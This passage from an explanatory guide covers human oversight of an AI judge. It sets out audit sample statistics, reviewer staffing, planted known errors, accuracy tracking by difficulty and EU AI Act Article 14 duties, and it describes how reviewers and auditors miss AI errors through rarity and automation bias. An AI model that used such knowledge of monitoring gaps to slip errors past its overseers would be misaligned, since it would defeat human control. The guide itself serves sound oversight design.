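After the launch, the team should record the AI judge's answer to every deferred case, keep it hidden from the reviewers, and have specialists settle a sample of the cases where the judge and the reviewers disagree. If specialists side with the judge in more than half of the sampled disagreements in the band nearest the threshold, the team is deferring too many cases. The team should repeat the comparison whenever the judge changes, because a new model may have low confidence on different cases.

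### Audit the cases that nobody reads

Deferral cannot catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, like those in the fact-checking study, so the team also needs to check a random sample of the 9,000 cases the AI decided on its own.

Suppose auditors check 100 of them a day for 30 days and find no errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate, *p*, is the rate at which a clean sample of 3,000 would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

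(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

At that rate, the judge would still make about nine errors a day. If the auditors had found three errors, the upper limit would be about 0.26%, or 23 errors a day.

This calculation assumes that auditors recognize every error. If they catch only some, the limit is higher:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (cases audited × share of errors caught)

| Share of errors that auditors catch | Upper limit after 3,000 clean audits | Errors a day at that limit | Clean audits needed for a 0.1% limit |
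|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 9 | 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | 13 | 4,300 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 18 | 6,000 |
| 14% | 0.71% | 64 | 21,400 |

The lower rows are realistic. Radiologists missed as many as 30% of the cancers that Evans and colleagues added to routine screening, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 14% of planted dangerous commands. People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer.

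The team can add known errors to the audit pile to estimate what share of errors its auditors catch. If they catch 70 out of 100, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%. Auditors should give their own answer before they see the judge's, to limit automation bias.

Auditors can also mistake correct verdicts for errors. If they dispute 1% of the judge's correct verdicts, 3,000 audits will produce about 30 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real errors. A specialist therefore has to confirm each reported error before the team counts it.

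A small daily sample is slow to reveal a sudden fault. If the judge's error rate rose to 1% after an update, the judge would make 90 errors a day, but the first day's 100 audits would have a 37% chance of including none of them. The team would need three days of audits for a 95% chance of sampling at least one. It can audit extra high-stakes cases to find serious faults sooner, but it should count these separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. If audits keep finding no errors while users keep winning appeals, the auditors are probably missing errors.

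### Staff for the busiest hour

The team should plan by hours rather than by number of cases, because deferred cases take longer than ordinary ones. Here the deferred cases take 50 hours a day in total, but a daily total doesn't show which periods are busiest.

If 100 cases arrive in an average hour, they contain five hours of work, so five reviewers could just keep up if cases arrived evenly. Real cases arrive in clusters and vary in length. A standard queueing formula that allows for both gives these average waits:

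| | 100 cases an hour | 115 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers | 1.8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Eight reviewers | 10 seconds | 24 seconds |

With six reviewers, a 15% increase in cases makes the average wait six times as long. The same increase would have little effect on a team of eight, but those reviewers would be idle more than a third of the time, on average. They could spend that time on audits, which they can postpone when the queue grows.

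No team can afford enough reviewers to cover every surge, as Waymo found when a power cut triggered help requests from hundreds of its cars at once. The team has to decide in advance what to do with cases that nobody reviews in time. It could withhold the answer, release it with a warning or use the judge's best guess. The choice should depend on which mistake is easier to undo. A doubtful film recommendation can be released using the judge's best guess, but an agent's request to delete a customer's records should wait.

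But waiting can be unsafe, as it was when the taxis stopped in traffic. The team should count the cases settled by default and check some of them afterwards. If the count rises every afternoon, or reviewers become much faster whenever the queue is long, too few people are on duty.

The timing of breaks matters as well as the number of cases. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at one European airport usually change position about every 20 minutes. Reading a model's answers is a different task from searching X-rays, so the team would have to find a suitable interval between breaks by comparing reviewers' accuracy early and late in a session.

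### Give reviewers a workable job

Even a team with enough reviewers can give them a task that nobody could do well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with specialists in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly, or to make sure borderline answers were graded fairly.

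The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its decisions, make a meaningful contribution and have contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues based 12 recommendations for reviewers' software on these wishes and on research in work design (the study of how a job's content and organization affect motivation). The workshops recorded participants' preferences but did not measure how many errors participants caught. Targeted checking may feel better to reviewers but still miss unfamiliar kinds of errors, so it cannot replace the random audit.

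### Keep people in practice

Reviewers who see only the cases the AI defers may forget what an ordinary answer looks like. Each day, the team could mix 100 cases the AI has decided into the 1,000 deferred ones, without telling reviewers which are which. At one minute each, the added cases would take 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

The same 100 cases can serve as the random audit. If reviewers get 98% of ordinary cases right, about two of their answers a day will differ from the judge's because of their own mistakes, and a specialist can settle those quickly. But reviewers would spend less time on each case than a dedicated auditor would, so they would catch fewer of the judge's errors.

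The argument for returning ordinary cases to human reviewers comes mainly from flying, where pilots lost some of the skills they didn't use but kept the rest. No one has tested whether returning these cases preserves the skill of judging AI answers, or whether 100 a day would be enough.

The evidence for planting cases with known answers is stronger, and most of it comes from airports. Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance.

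#### Better detection, but only of similar targets

Planted targets can help people find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar shapes, with and without extra searches that contained a planted target. In one experiment, the extra searches raised the share of targets found in the regular searches from 68% to 76%. Most of the benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, although students who also received feedback were more accurate overall.

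The benefit did not spread to different targets. When students looked for two letters and the researchers planted only one, they got no better at detecting the other. A team that plants only factual errors might therefore make reviewers better at spotting those but no better at noticing a breach of privacy. The team should keep adding new kinds of error found in audits and appeals, though it cannot plant a kind that nobody has discovered.

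The students also saw planted targets in between a sixth and a quarter of their searches, far more often than airport screeners do. At that rate, the team would have to review at least 200 planted cases a day on top of its 1,000, which would add at least ten hours of work. The evidence for improved detection comes from searches of letters and baggage, not from reviews of AI outputs.

#### How many planted cases make a fair test

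Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how well planted images measure individual performance. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Their measure of reliability was the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. It rises with the number of images in a predictable way:

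new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the current reliability, and *k* is the number of images behind the new score divided by the number behind the current one. On average, a screener needed 125 images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8 (214 images) and ideally more than 0.9 (481 images).

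The imaginary team could plant 30 cases a day, or three for each of its ten reviewers, which would take an hour and a half. If its planted cases worked as well as the airport's images, the team would need about two months to get a rough score for each reviewer, and three and a half to get one good enough to justify retraining. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take almost eight months, by which time the reviewer's skill might have changed. Planted cases are therefore better for measuring the whole team's performance than for ranking its members.

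Screeners' scores on planted images also predicted how well they found real objects. The airport ran nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of the items. For a typical screener, scoring one standard deviation higher on planted images corresponded to catching about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so finding 90% of planted images does not mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats.

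#### Realism and trust

Tests become less useful when people recognize them. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners found about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. At the European airport, screeners detected a growing share of the planted images over the four years, either because they improved or because they had seen the images before. As scores approached 90%, it became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

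A planted error can also lead reviewers to trust the AI judge less than its record deserves and start overruling good decisions, if they think the judge made the mistake. The team should tell reviewers in advance that it plants cases, identify each planted case right after the reviewer answers, and leave it out of the judge's error count.

Screeners may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. Reviewers who learn that a suspicious case was not a planted test need to keep investigating it.

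### Track accuracy by difficulty

Besides making reviewers look worse when their case mix gets harder, a single accuracy figure can hide a real decline when the mix gets easier, as in this invented example:

| Month | Moderate cases | Hard cases | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with March's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 600, 85% correct | 400, 65% correct | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| April | 300, 85% correct | 700, 65% correct | 71.0% | 77.0% |
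| May | 700, 82% correct | 300, 60% correct | 75.4% | 73.2% |

Overall accuracy falls by six points in April, although reviewers are as good as before on each kind of case. In May it recovers to 75.4%, although they have become worse at both kinds. The last column removes the effect of the changing mix by applying each month's accuracy to March's proportions of moderate and hard cases:

0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 60% = 73.2%

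The airport tests show how much difficulty can vary. Buser and colleagues' results imply that, under one set of conditions, an average screener would catch about 82% of hidden guns in the simplest tests, 61% in medium ones and 35% in the hardest. A screener who by chance got several hard tests would look less skilled than an equally good colleague. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results and allowing for what makes an image difficult, such as the object's angle and the clutter in the bag.

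For AI answers, the judge's confidence is a convenient measure of difficulty, but its meaning can change when the team updates the judge. Reviewers' own ratings are unreliable too. The clinicians in the deferral experiment found cases easy but got many of them wrong. A better measure is a set of planted cases whose difficulty the team has already tested with other people. The team should keep some of these cases fixed so that monthly scores are comparable, and replace the rest before reviewers learn to recognize them.

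If accuracy falls on the unchanged cases, the reviewers are probably doing worse. If it falls only on new deferred cases, those cases have probably become harder in a way the bands do not capture.

### When people are no better than the judge

The comparison in each confidence band may show that reviewers add nothing, even where the judge's confidence is lowest. This would not be unusual. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would do alone. Much of that evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Their results varied widely, and most used simpler systems than today's language models.

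The team can try to make its reviewers better at the deferred cases, or give them different work.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence on AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Send deferred cases to experts | 167 hours a day, if each of the 1,000 cases takes ten minutes | Little, because the main rating studies used crowd workers |
| Show search results and quotations without a verdict | More time for each case | Helped new fact-checkers, but not practised ones |
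| Split each case into smaller questions | The AI may leave out the question that matters | Mixed, with the worst results on deception |
| Move people to auditing and setting rules | Nobody reviews the uncertain cases | Untested as a replacement for deferral |

Expert review costs less if experts see fewer cases. Giving them only the 100 cases on which the judge is least confident would take about 17 hours of expert time a day. The team should first try this on a few hundred cases, because the least confident cases may include questions on which experts also disagree.

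People who are no more accurate than the judge when working at a reviewer's pace may still be useful as auditors, because auditors can spend longer on each case. The 50 hours a day previously spent on deferred cases would allow half an hour for each of 100 audited cases, enough to look up sources or consult a colleague. If people still cannot tell who is right after half an hour, their audits will not reveal the judge's errors, and the team will have to rely on later evidence, such as complaints or a diagnosis.

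*Keeping an Eye on AI* calls one version of this work systemic oversight. People look for patterns over days or weeks, rather than correcting single outputs as they appear, and then retrain the system or redesign the task. They might notice that the judge is too lenient with answers in one language. They can also write clearer rules for the judge to apply in cases where experts disagree.

Margondai and colleagues favour such a move towards specifying what AI should do and checking the results. They acknowledge that experiments support it but that workplace data hardly show it yet. The move also brings back the problems of monitoring, because auditors look for rare errors and get less practice at deciding cases. The team would need to keep planting known errors for auditors to find and giving them some ordinary cases to decide without AI.

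### What the EU AI Act requires

People may be needed for legal reasons as well as for accuracy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An AI judge that only checked a general chatbot's answers would not usually be classed as high-risk.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

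- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It does not otherwise set how many cases people must review or how many errors they must catch. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

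A warning about automation bias would be a weak safeguard on its own, since the evidence suggests that people follow wrong advice even when they have reason to be careful. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. Compliance will also be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. Unlike a written procedure, results from audits and planted cases would at least show an inspector how often the overseers catch errors.

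Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

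The delay came partly from missing technical standards, which are meant to give companies a recognized way to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only the quality management standard as finished and the rest as in development.
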